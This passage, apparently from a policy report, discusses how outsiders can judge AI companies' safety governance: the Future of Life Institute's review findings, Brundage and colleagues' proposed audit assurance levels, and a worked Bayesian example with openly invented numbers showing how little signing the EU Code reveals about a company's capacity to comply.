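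Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the scores rest largely on public material, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. These four companies scored lowest, which may reflect weak safety functions or simply that they told the reviewers less.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the totals for judging who has authority. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of its executives, and they recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. At Meta, they judged the written whistleblower policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a problem that a framework alone would not have revealed.

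Signing also did not stop companies from weakening their safety pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their danger limits. All of them except Meta are full signatories. They might have retreated further without the Code, so this does not show that it had no effect, but it is evidence against the idea that signing preserves a company's existing safety promises.

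### What outsiders can and cannot verify

An outsider can learn from public documents that a company has a framework, when the company published it, which positions the framework names, and whether a report accompanied a particular model. They can also compare versions to see what the company removed. Most of the evidence in the cross-company table is of this kind.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is not enough because public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety test, whether its result would hold in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Evidence about internal roles has the same problem. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, but outsiders would need internal records to learn how often the officer has asked for a delay and what happened next.

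The paper proposes audits in which independent experts interview staff and review confidential material, including governance records and the allocation of computing power. They would cover the whole company, because a model can pass its tests while the company handles the results badly. An auditor could compare the date of a launch decision with the date testing finished, then ask the testers whether anyone had pressed them to hurry.

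Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for such audits. Auditors depend less on what the company tells them as the levels rise, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The first level is the best current practice, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so outsiders in 2026 still have to trust much of what even a well-audited company tells them.

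In the audit that Illinois will require, auditors could confirm that a company followed its framework without checking whether the framework gave the safety staff enough authority. The broader audits described in the paper would also compare the company's practices with outside standards. If auditors used the Code as one of those standards, they could check the separation of roles in Measure 8.1, which no other law in this comparison requires.

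### A worked example of what a signature is worth

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The answer depends on the numbers here, which are invented.

Suppose that 50 of 100 AI companies have the capacity to comply with the Code. If 90% of the capable companies sign, and 70% of the others also sign because signing is easy, the signatories will be 45 capable companies and 35 incapable ones. Learning that a company has signed then raises the probability that it is capable from 50% to about 56% (45 of 80).

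In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *a* the share of capable companies that would sign and *b* the share of incapable ones, the new probability is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The ratio of *a* to *b*, here 90 to 70, matters most. If every company would sign, the ratio is 1 and a signature provides no evidence.

A refusal would be more informative in this example. Only 5 capable companies refuse, compared with 15 incapable ones, so the probability that a refusing company is capable falls to 25%. But the assumption that capable companies refuse less often may be wrong for a company such as Meta, which had enough lawyers to manage without the Code. If large, experienced companies were just as likely to refuse as companies without any capacity, a refusal would not help tell them apart.

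How much a signature changes an estimate also depends on the starting probability. An outsider might reasonably start at 90% for a company with long-established audit and compliance departments, such as Microsoft, and a signature would raise this only to 92%. For an unknown start-up, a signature would raise the estimate from 20% to about 24%. In both cases, the signature alone would be weak evidence.

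Suppose that each signatory must also file a Model Report. If nobody checks the reports, perhaps 95% of capable companies and 85% of incapable ones would file an acceptable one. A company that has signed and filed an acceptable report would then have a 59% chance of being capable, hardly more than after signing alone.

If AI Office staff read each report closely, question the company about its release decision and reject poor answers, 80% of capable companies and 30% of incapable ones might pass. Passing would then raise the probability that a company is capable from 56% to 77%. If 90% of capable companies but only 15% of incapable ones would pass a further audit, in which outsiders read the minutes and interviewed the testers, passing that too would raise the probability to 95%.

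The last step assumes that the audit is independent of the AI Office's review. If the auditors mostly reread the report that the AI Office had already accepted, a company that had fooled the AI Office would probably fool the auditors too, and 95% would be too high.

An expensive commitment, like checking, can make a signature better evidence that a company is capable. Suppose companies could sign only after appointing an independent risk executive and giving the testers a guaranteed budget. If 80% of capable companies signed and 20% of incapable ones did, a signature would raise the probability that a company is capable from 50% to 80%, even with no later checks.

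None of these percentages measures the EU's effect. The calculation gives the same result whether a company is capable because it built a safety team in 2023 or because it had to build one in 2026 to get its Model Report accepted. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need to know what the company could do before it signed.
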